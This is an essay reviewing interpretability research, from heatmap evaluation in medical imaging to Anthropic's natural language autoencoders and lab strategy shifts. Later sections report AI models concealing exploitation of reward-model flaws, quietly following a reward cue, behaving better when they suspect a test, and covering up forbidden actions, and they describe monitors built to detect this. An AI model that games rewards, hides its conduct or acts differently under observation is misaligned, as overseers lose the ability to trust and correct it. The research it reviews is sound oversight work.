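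The answers about checking are more worrying. Fifteen people had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, which tests whether they are plausible. Twelve had used a quantitative measure. Eight hadn't checked at all, and five of them assumed the explanations were correct because they matched what they expected. Yet 26 of the 34 said the method had helped them significantly or moderately, although Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had a good experience may have been more willing to take part. Satisfied users have little reason to look for a better method.

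### Three counts of papers

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at 12 large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that looked convincing, and 58% included some form of quantitative evaluation. User studies appeared in 22%, though fewer than a quarter of those studies involved experts in the relevant field.

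By 2020, the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence had fallen, and the share with quantitative evaluation had risen slightly. User studies stayed at around 20%. The count doesn't show whether the published criticism caused these changes or whether conferences were asking for more quantitative evidence.

Quantitative evaluations could also measure plausibility. In a wider set of 361 papers, Nauta and colleagues list about 60 that compared explanations with predictions from domain knowledge, and five that randomized a model's weights to see whether the explanation changed. The difference is striking, even though the randomization test was only two years old in 2020 and doesn't suit every kind of explanation.

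Moshkovitz and colleagues covered 617 later papers from three machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They had Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. By its count, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, 11% claimed to include a user study and 18% were mainly about attribution. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by answering the same questions themselves, and they agreed with 22. The model recorded only what each paper claimed, so a weak test of faithfulness counted as much as a good one.

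The lowest figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of scientific literature. Only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. The researchers reviewed those and found that 128 had tested explanations with people, or 0.7% of the total.

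This figure is better read as a minimum, because the search would miss any paper whose abstract described its user study without using the search terms. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their search had missed nine out of ten such studies, the share would be only 7%.

The three figures for user studies (22%, 11% and less than 1%) can't be read as a trend, because they cover different publications and come from reviewers, a language model and a keyword search respectively. The choice of conferences alone can account for the drop from 22% to 11%. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their method to 2025 papers from a computer vision conference and a language conference, both of which Nauta and colleagues had included for earlier years, about 19% and 20% claimed a user study. The 58% and 56% figures are close only by coincidence, because one covers any quantitative evaluation and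 the other covers only claims about faithfulness.

### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

Counts of papers show how researchers test new methods. Medical imaging better shows what users did after the criticism, because researchers in that field carefully tested heatmaps while their colleagues kept publishing them.

Many medical papers had used heatmaps to locate disease, which goes beyond explaining a network's answer. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested how well eight methods did this on two public collections of chest X-rays, one for collapsed lungs and one for pneumonia, both with the diseased areas marked.

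The score combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that are in the diseased area, and recall is the share of the diseased area that the heatmap highlights. If the disease covers 100 pixels and a heatmap highlights 200, of which 50 are diseased, precision is 25% and recall is 50%. Lowering the cut-off for highlighting a pixel raises recall and usually reduces precision. The score is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, so a perfect heatmap scores 1.

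| Source of the map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to mark the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the marks on earlier X-rays | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Worst heatmap method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

The third row is a baseline that uses neither the classifier nor the new X-ray. It is the same map every time, showing where the disease usually is. On collapsed lungs, Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from this baseline. On pneumonia, the baseline beat every heatmap method except XRAI. Two of the smoothed methods, including SmoothGrad, located pneumonia better when the classifier's weights were random than when they were trained.

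A low score doesn't prove that a heatmap is unfaithful, since the network may rely on something outside the diseased area, such as the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. But a doctor who used that heatmap to locate the disease would still be misled.

Arun and colleagues also ran the randomization test, and their results were nearly the reverse of the original study's. Guided backpropagation passed on both collections, while XRAI, which had been best at finding disease, failed on both. They used a different pass mark, which required the map to change as much as it would for another patient's X-ray. XRAI also starts by dividing the image into regions that stay the same whatever the network has learned. Julius Adebayo, who led the original randomization study, was on the team.

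Their advice was practical. Anyone who wants to know where a disease is should train a network to find it.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared how well heatmaps and radiologists located findings on X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lungs, as the reference. Three others outlined the same findings independently, which showed how well a person could be expected to match the reference. The main measure was the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together. If the reference covers 100 pixels, the heatmap covers 150, and they share 50, the result is 50/200, or 0.25.

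Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' on average, and 76.2% lower for lung lesions. Compared with the radiologists, it did worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. It beat them on two findings, including consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

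The network recognised medical devices in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.969, where 1 is perfect, but the hottest point of the heatmap was on the device only 35.7% of the time. Saporta and colleagues could not say whether the heatmap was wrong or the network was relying on something else in the picture. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* concluded that the maps might not be ready for "prime time".

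Also in 2021, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, brought the criticism to readers of a medical journal, The Lancet Digital Health. But in one talk, Ghassemi supported using explanations to audit AI systems and catch their flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report *Trust and accuracy*.

### Grad-CAM after the criticism

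Medical researchers kept using heatmaps. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies from 2017 to 2024 that applied explanation methods to cancer scans. More than half of them, 200, came out in 2024, six years after the first randomization test. Visual explanations were the main type in 163 studies, and 73 of those used Grad-CAM or its predecessor, CAM.

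Other reviews also found that Grad-CAM was the most common explanation method. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* recorded 76 uses of explanation methods, of which 36 were Grad-CAM. In *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, 47 of 127 studies used an explanation method, and 31 of those used Grad-CAM.

These numbers can exaggerate how much explanations matter in medicine, because many medical AI papers don't include any. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found them in only 40 of 213 studies. Of the 20 studies in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, 15 never mentioned explanations, and none tested whether clinicians understood one.

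Criticism doesn't seem to have led to much testing either. In the cancer review, 178 of the 371 studies reported no check of their explanations. Expert or user opinion was the most common check, in 104 studies. Only ten relied on quantitative measures, and Fotopoulos and colleagues note that these mostly assessed the model's predictions instead of the explanations. *StoneXAI-Net*, a paper on kidney stones, criticizes work in this field, where "the explanation is demonstrated rather than assessed".

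SHAP now rivals heatmaps in cancer imaging. Among studies of CT scans, 50 used SHAP and 29 used Grad-CAM. Criticism of heatmaps may have contributed, but the type of data is a simpler explanation. Many cancer studies convert scans into tables of measurements, such as a tumour's shape and texture, before giving them to a model, and SHAP suits such tables better than heatmaps do. In mammography studies, SHAP was rare and Grad-CAM was still well ahead.

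### What its users reply

Some researchers who still use Grad-CAM have a good reason not to follow the advice to train a network that locates disease. Experts would have to mark the disease on thousands of images to train it. *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection* cites the lack of hand-drawn labels as its reason for using the hottest part of each Grad-CAM map to draw boxes around problems in X-rays. This is a fair reason to try the method, but somebody still has to mark at least a few hundred images to check whether the boxes are accurate.

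Others have lowered their claims. In *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention built a model to detect tuberculosis in immigrants' chest X-rays. They looked at a small selection of heatmaps from Grad-CAM and XRAI but called this step "primarily exploratory" because they had no marks to check the maps against. *PulmoX-Net* warns that Grad-CAM gives only coarse locations. It also reports that clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 heatmaps at 4.39 out of 5 on average, but all 100 came from X-rays that the network had classified correctly, which is where a heatmap is most likely to look right.

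A third reply is that heatmaps help doctors. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, equivalent to going from about 30 mistakes to one, and they were about 25% faster. But they had already seen the images, and a heatmap shows the AI's predicted tumour location, so the gain may have come from practice or from seeing the AI's answer.

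*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies with clinicians. One of them, with 35 neurosurgeons, measured the effect of the AI's prediction separately from the effect of a heatmap. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The improvement from adding the heatmap was not significant. In another study, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses.

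Clinicians nevertheless found explanations useful in 20 of the 22 studies that directly measured this. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 of the 51 studies as having a high risk of bias, mostly because so few clinicians took part. Only six studies were designed to measure whether explanations stop doctors from accepting an AI's mistakes, and just two of them found a benefit. In one of the other four, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases where researchers had deliberately made it give a wrong answer.

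Doctors who feel that heatmaps help them will probably ask for them again, whether or not the heatmaps improve their decisions. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* shows how poor the maps can be. A radiologist rated 150 maps from a standard network for three-dimensional scans. Thirty-seven highlighted the right slice, and none pointed to the core of the lesion. The paper promotes a rival method, but the radiologist did not know which method had produced each map.

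Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply to the critics more generally in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. Their title and Ghassemi's recommendation are easier to reconcile than they sound, because an auditor who uses heatmaps to decide what to test next can tolerate many bad ones, but a doctor can't when relying on a single map for a single patient.

### Ease, cost and habit

Ease has better direct evidence than any other cause of adoption. It was the most common answer in the survey, and Fotopoulos and colleagues say methods such as Grad-CAM dominate largely because they are easy to implement and work with many networks. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* likewise says heatmap methods are widely used because they are "simple and practical". These are the judgments of people in the field, who did not measure the effect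 of ease.

Free code is a large part of what makes a method easy to use, but it explains less about which method researchers choose as more methods have it. Only four of the 34 survey respondents had trouble finding ready-made software. When a researcher can run five heatmap methods from one package, the package can't be the reason for choosing Grad-CAM over the other four.

Low computing requirements also explain only part of a method's popularity. Grad-CAM needs only one backward pass, which must have helped, but SHAP became one of the most popular methods even though it is slow. Ten of the 34 respondents reported difficulties with the computing power or data their method needed, but they had used it anyway.

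Habit better explains why one method stays ahead. A researcher who picks Grad-CAM because earlier papers used it adds one more paper for the next researcher to follow, so a method's lead can outlast whatever created it, including a demonstration. This would also explain why criticism had so little effect, since a new user sees hundreds of papers with heatmaps and perhaps one that questions them. The 16 people who cited popularity fit this account, but nobody has tested it by tracking researchers' choices over time.

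The lack of alternatives matters most for large language models. It is only a partial excuse in medicine, where researchers can use a readable model or, if they can pay for the labels, train a network to mark disease. Only 21 of the 371 cancer studies relied entirely on readable models, though.

### Prestige, funding and law

If prestige decided which heatmap methods people used, Google's should be ahead. Google researchers created integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and XRAI, while Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP came out of American universities. Ud Din and colleagues counted how many of their 51 studies used each method:

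| Method | Studies |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 20 |
| SHAP | 9 |
| LIME | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 6 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 |
| Deconvnet | 1 |
| XRAI | 0 |

Prestige is a more likely reason that researchers adopted sparse autoencoders. Anthropic and Google DeepMind made the best-known ones, and few others could afford to train them at that scale. The effect of prestige is hard to separate here from the effects of money and free tools.

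Funding probably influenced which methods were developed more than which ones people chose. DARPA's programme paid for explanations of complicated models, and charities paid for mechanistic interpretability. Of the 617 recent conference papers, 77% proposed a new method, so inventing tools had plenty of support. A doctor or engineer choosing between finished tools has no obvious reason to care who paid for them.

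Regulation seems to have had little influence on the choice of methods so far. Only three of the 34 respondents named compliance with regulations as a goal of their explanations. But most worked in universities, and companies that sell medical software may feel more pressure. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI for cancer diagnosis as high-risk and requires that users be able to interpret its output, but it doesn't favour heatmaps over other explanations.

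### Good pictures that weren't enough

The visual format of heatmaps helped them gain use in medicine. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* says that researchers often used Grad-CAM and a close variant "because they are easy to visualize". Radiologists already work by examining regions of an image, and a heatmap highlights such regions. This is evidence that convenient images aided adoption, but it shows little about whether beautiful or striking ones did.

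If researchers chose methods on looks alone, guided backpropagation should have done better. Its pictures are much sharper than Grad-CAM's blurry patches, and Arun and colleagues cite a study in which eye specialists rated it highly. Yet it appears in only two of the 51 studies with clinicians. The deconvnet, which also produces detailed pictures, appears in one. Criticism may have discouraged researchers from using guided backpropagation, since it failed the best-known randomization test. They may also have avoided it because its maps barely change from label to label.

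LIME had perhaps the most memorable demonstration, the husky in the snow, but it hasn't become the standard method for medical images. One of the 127 studies in the oral cancer review used it. Feature visualization and activation atlases produced some of the field's most attractive pictures, but neither is among the 33 methods in the review of studies with clinicians. They were at a disadvantage there because they don't explain a model's answer for an individual patient's scan.

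Probes, the small classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations, spread without such pictures. Probe results usually appear as accuracy figures in a table. Probes take little compute, almost anyone who can train a classifier can build one, and researchers could use them to answer a question they were already asking. Researchers responded to criticism of probes by adding baselines, and in 2025 they were still judging sparse autoencoders by whether they outperformed ordinary probes.

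## Written explanations and the checks researchers now use

Researchers use a probe to answer one question they have chosen in advance, and the result is usually a number. They would often prefer an explanation they can read. A language model will write one if asked, but the explanation may describe a method the model didn't use, as happened when Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59. In May 2026, Anthropic released a tool that produces text from a model's activations instead of asking the model about itself.

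*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA compresses an activation and then tries to rebuild it, but the compressed version is a few short paragraphs of English rather than a list of numbered features.

### From activation to text and back

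Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes three copies of one language model:

- The target is the model that researchers want to understand. Training leaves it unchanged.
- The verbalizer receives a single activation from the target, inserted into its prompt in place of a word, and writes a description.
- The reconstructor receives only the description and calculates an activation from it.

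Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns from gradients, while the verbalizer learns by trial and error. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to smaller reconstruction errors.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

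FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If the activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the average squared error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't reward a description for being true, or even readable. The verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had shown Opus snippets of text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. This initial training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

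The researchers acknowledge that their request to Opus "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The descriptions sound like accounts of a model's thoughts partly because the verbalizer learned from another model's guesses at what those thoughts would be. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* points out that this explanatory style persists through the later training, so the descriptions' plausibility is poor evidence that they are faithful.

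### True themes and false details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in five settings where they could anticipate what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the text implied it. NLAs for three Claude models improved during training, but some gains were small. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%, so most of its ability was there before the training on reconstruction began. The researchers note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests compare stages of training and don't show that an NLA is better than a simpler method.

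The evidence against a private code is stronger. When the researchers shuffled the points in a description, paraphrased it or translated it into French, the reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor was evidently relying on what the text meant.

But many of the details were false. Given an activation from a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The training score helps explain such errors, because a wrong detail on the right subject can still help the reconstructor. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims hurt the reconstruction most on average, followed by false but related claims and then unrelated ones. These differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

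The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved, so a higher FVE doesn't guarantee a more truthful description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring tokens. They gave more weight to such themes and claims when reading the descriptions. These findings all concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it, unlike claims about the model's thoughts.

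### Changing the words to change the model

The paper's opening case study concerns a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description of Opus 4.6 already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. To test this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They passed both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other to get a direction Δ, and added it to the model's activation:

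new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. With a large enough α, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and mostly ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and it produced some odd lines, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

Pushing a model toward "mouse" might make it write "mouse" whether or not it had a plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and Opus almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers would bring a penalty. Pushing the model along the resulting direction produced more odd answers than a random direction, although the edit didn't ask for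 odd numbers. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to reproduce on the public version of the model.

In a third case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer beforehand. Attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how sparse autoencoder features affect an output, supported this. They showed that features for "ends with 91" were active while Opus was still reading the problem.

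Anthropic mainly uses NLAs to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The researchers read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as aware if any description referred to an evaluation. By this measure, 16% of responses were aware in a test of destructive coding, where Claude never said it suspected a test. The figure was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% in ordinary conversations. Measured awareness also fell or stayed level when the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic.

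The measure seems to move in the right direction, but it can't show how often Claude believes it is in a test. In a test that gives Claude an opportunity for blackmail, the NLA detected suspicion less often than Claude openly expressed it. Even descriptions of tokens right beside those expressions missed it. A more basic problem is that the verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might recognise a benchmark from traces in the activation even if the target had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could make such inferences, though they think these are limited because it sees only one activation.

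### Auditing a model with a secret

The researchers also tried NLAs on the hidden-objective exercise that Anthropic's human teams had worked on in 2025. The target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had been trained on invented documents about an Oxford study that supposedly listed 52 flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of the flaws and conceal that it was doing so. An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the target knew it was exploiting documented flaws.

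Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when those agents had other interpretability tools. NLAs didn't help when agents could search the documents from the target's early training, because a search for "reward model" found the Oxford study almost immediately.

The choice of layer made the task easier. The researchers trained the NLA just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

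An essay on the EA Forum, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that NLAs fail both as a way to understand a model and as a practical tool. A user can't trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the verbalizer may invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede both points. The audit results count against the claim that NLAs have no practical value, but they don't address the objection about invented thoughts. Another critique, *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, reports that an NLA can name something that influenced a model without indicating whether it changed the outcome. This is a serious gap for an investigator, because a model may register a hint and still give the answer it would have given without it.

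One comparison tested verbalizers adapted to answer specific questions about activations against models that had only learned to reproduce the text before each activation. The simpler models were often as good and cost less to train. An NLA also writes about 500 tokens for every activation, which makes it impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Anthropic released code, NLAs for several open models and an interactive page with the paper, so researchers again got free tools and a persuasive demonstration at the same time. Neuronpedia (2026), which hosts the page, tells visitors that the method lets people "read a model's internal thoughts in plain English". The paper makes much more cautious claims and, unlike the early heatmap papers, includes measurements of how often its explanations were wrong.

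### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time showed apparent responses in parts of the salmon's brain. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 volumes contain only noise and each test has a one in a thousand chance of a false positive, about ten volumes will appear to respond.

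The equivalent in AI is the randomization test, with a random network in place of the salmon. The paper turns it into a general statistical test. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to B random ones, count the number k of random networks that score at least as well, and calculate

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

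The paper applies this test to probes. One set predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative from BERT's activations. Probes on every layer clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. Like sparse autoencoders, probes can pick up on single words, such as "awful", even when the network is untrained. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. In a third experiment, probes predicted the locations of places from their names. Much of that information was already in the word vectors that enter the network, but probes on the trained network's final layers did clearly better than those on random networks. Some findings therefore pass the test, which separates what the network learned from what was already in the words.

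The salmon's problem had a simple statistical remedy. *The Dead Salmons* argues that interpretability has a deeper one, because several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first declare which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure errors. An explanation e then has an average error

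L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D is the chosen measure of error. They would report the error that remains, the uncertainty of the estimate and any other explanations that do as well.

### When interventions mislead

Interventions can also mislead, although circuit researchers often regard them as the solution to plausible but unfaithful pictures. If changing a component changes the output, the component seems to matter, but it may not.

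Subspace patching, a common intervention, copies the activation along a single direction from one run of a network into another. Makelov and colleagues (2023) showed that this can create an illusion by activating a pathway the network wasn't using. Suppose an activation has two numbers, (c, d). The first records whether a text is about John or Mary, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0 on ordinary text, though a later layer would write "Mary" if it became negative. The network gets the name through a different pathway.

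The activation is (1, 0) for John and (−1, 0) for Mary. A researcher takes the diagonal direction (1, 1) and replaces John's component along it with Mary's. John's component is (0.5, 0.5) and Mary's is (−0.5, −0.5), so the patched activation is

(1, 0) − (0.5, 0.5) + (−0.5, −0.5) = (0, −1)

The second number is now −1, and the network outputs "Mary". The network never uses the diagonal direction on ordinary text, but the researcher would naturally conclude from this result that the direction stores the name. Steering with an edited NLA description could mislead in the same way, so the mouse rhymes alone can't prove that the model had planned "rabbit".

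Redundancy causes a different problem. *The Dead Salmons* gives an example in which an input X is 0 or 1, components A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. To test a proposed circuit, a researcher keeps some components and sets the rest to zero.

| Components kept | Output for X = 1 | Output for X = 0 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
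| A and B (whole network) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, component A and component B each reproduce the network's behavior perfectly on their own. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, since both are the same size. Only forcing each component to 1 separately shows that the network uses both.

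Méloux and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched toy networks, which are small enough to check completely, and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks. Many circuits remained after they kept only those that were both accurate and minimal. Nobody can try every circuit in a large language model, so a researcher who finds one that works doesn't know how many others would also work. Researchers therefore have reason to describe such a circuit as sufficient for the behaviour rather than as *the* mechanism behind it.

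### Checking a single claim

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the answer was in Russian, and NLA descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. The case is useful for showing what each check would add:

1. Compare with a random network. Researchers can run the whole procedure on networks with random weights. If the descriptions mention Russian just as often, they don't reflect anything the model learned.
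2. Compare with a simple baseline. Another language model could read the prompt alone and guess the user's first language. If it also answers "Russian", the guess didn't require access to the activations.
3. Test a rival explanation. The prompt mentioned vodka, which might have been enough to suggest Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced it with champagne, and the model still answered in Russian.
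4. Predict a new case. In five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the answer and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers then predicted that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. They searched the training data and found such examples.
5. Intervene. Researchers can edit "Russian" out of the description, steer the model with the difference and compare the effect with that of a random direction of the same size. They should also try more than one kind of intervention, because of the illusions described above.
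6. Report the failures and how the examples were picked. Readers need to know how many transcripts the researchers examined, and how many hypotheses led nowhere.

The fault found in the training data is the most convincing evidence in this case, because a false explanation would have been unlikely to lead researchers to something so specific. The evidence would be even stronger with a count of the NLA-inspired searches that found nothing.

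*The Dead Salmons* estimates that many of these checks take little compute. Researchers can randomly rotate a layer's activations or randomize one block of layers without retraining, and 20 random comparisons are enough for p to fall just below 0.05. The paper exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses, which is the use Anthropic recommends for NLAs. But readers may well take a hypothesis as a finding once a laboratory publishes it as a striking example.

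### Two laboratories change course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues recommend starting from a proxy task, an objective test where success would be evidence of progress toward making advanced AI safe. They also advocate "method minimalism", trying simple methods such as prompts and probes first and inventing new ones only if those fail.

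Their reasons include disappointment with their own research and rapid progress in AI, which means more safety problems can now be studied in current models. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they rebuilt activations with few features. Looking back, they didn't know what a better score on that measure showed, and they warned that it is easy for researchers in general to fool themselves. They learned far more from practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests.

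A demonstration also influenced them. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from its activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda introduced this as one of the case studies that had most shaped his thinking. This is unusually direct evidence that a single example affected a laboratory's choice of methods. Unlike a heatmap, the case solved a practical problem and had a numerical result by which to judge it.

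Anthropic's change in December 2026 had more to do with urgent safety work. Lindsey reports that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while turning activations into text is working well enough for Anthropic to use in production monitors, though not as a main line of defence.

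Criticism of the tools' validity seems to have mattered at Google DeepMind, mostly through tests its own team ran. But those tests measured how useful the tools were, not whether they could tell a trained network from a random one. Anthropic's stated reasons put much more weight on urgency. Both accounts come from the teams themselves, and a team may find it easier to announce a new opportunity than to discuss a past mistake.

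### The case for reverse-engineering

Ambitious research continues. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people were working full-time on this kind of reverse engineering in 2025, compared with 30 to 60 on pragmatic interpretability. These estimates are rough, and the October 2026 essay on single neurons may have encouraged more people to try the ambitious approach. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier written of a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers might understand AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. Nanda has become much more doubtful, and Robert Wiblin writes in the introduction to an interview with him that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead.

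An early commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected to choosing research by its expected impact. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, the commenter argued, and planning for results within ten years discourages the curiosity behind great discoveries. Others answered that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that these can substantially reduce AI's risks without a complete theory. The history of science offers examples for both sides, so the argument depends largely on how much time researchers have.

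Another commenter, a long-time sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, thought the failure had been foreseeable and blamed the approach's long dominance on a "genius worship culture" around Chris Olah. If this critic is right, reverse-engineering became popular because of prestige rather than its pictures.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a more specific case against judging everything by proxy tasks. Methods that look inside a model take extra effort, yet they have to compete with methods that don't, such as prompting. The research that wins this competition will survive, even if other research taught people more about how models work. Under Google DeepMind's guidelines, researchers have some room to follow their curiosity, but they should limit the time they spend exploring and then validate what they find on a proxy task.

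The limits of NLAs are another reason to continue ambitious mechanistic research. An NLA describes what an activation contains at one point and can't show which algorithm the model is running. It may also miss information that the model can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger planted in a model, which the model may be unable to describe even when mechanistic methods can detect it. They also used attribution graphs to check the NLA's account of the rigged calculator. Those graphs came from the ambitious research that both laboratories have since made less of a priority.
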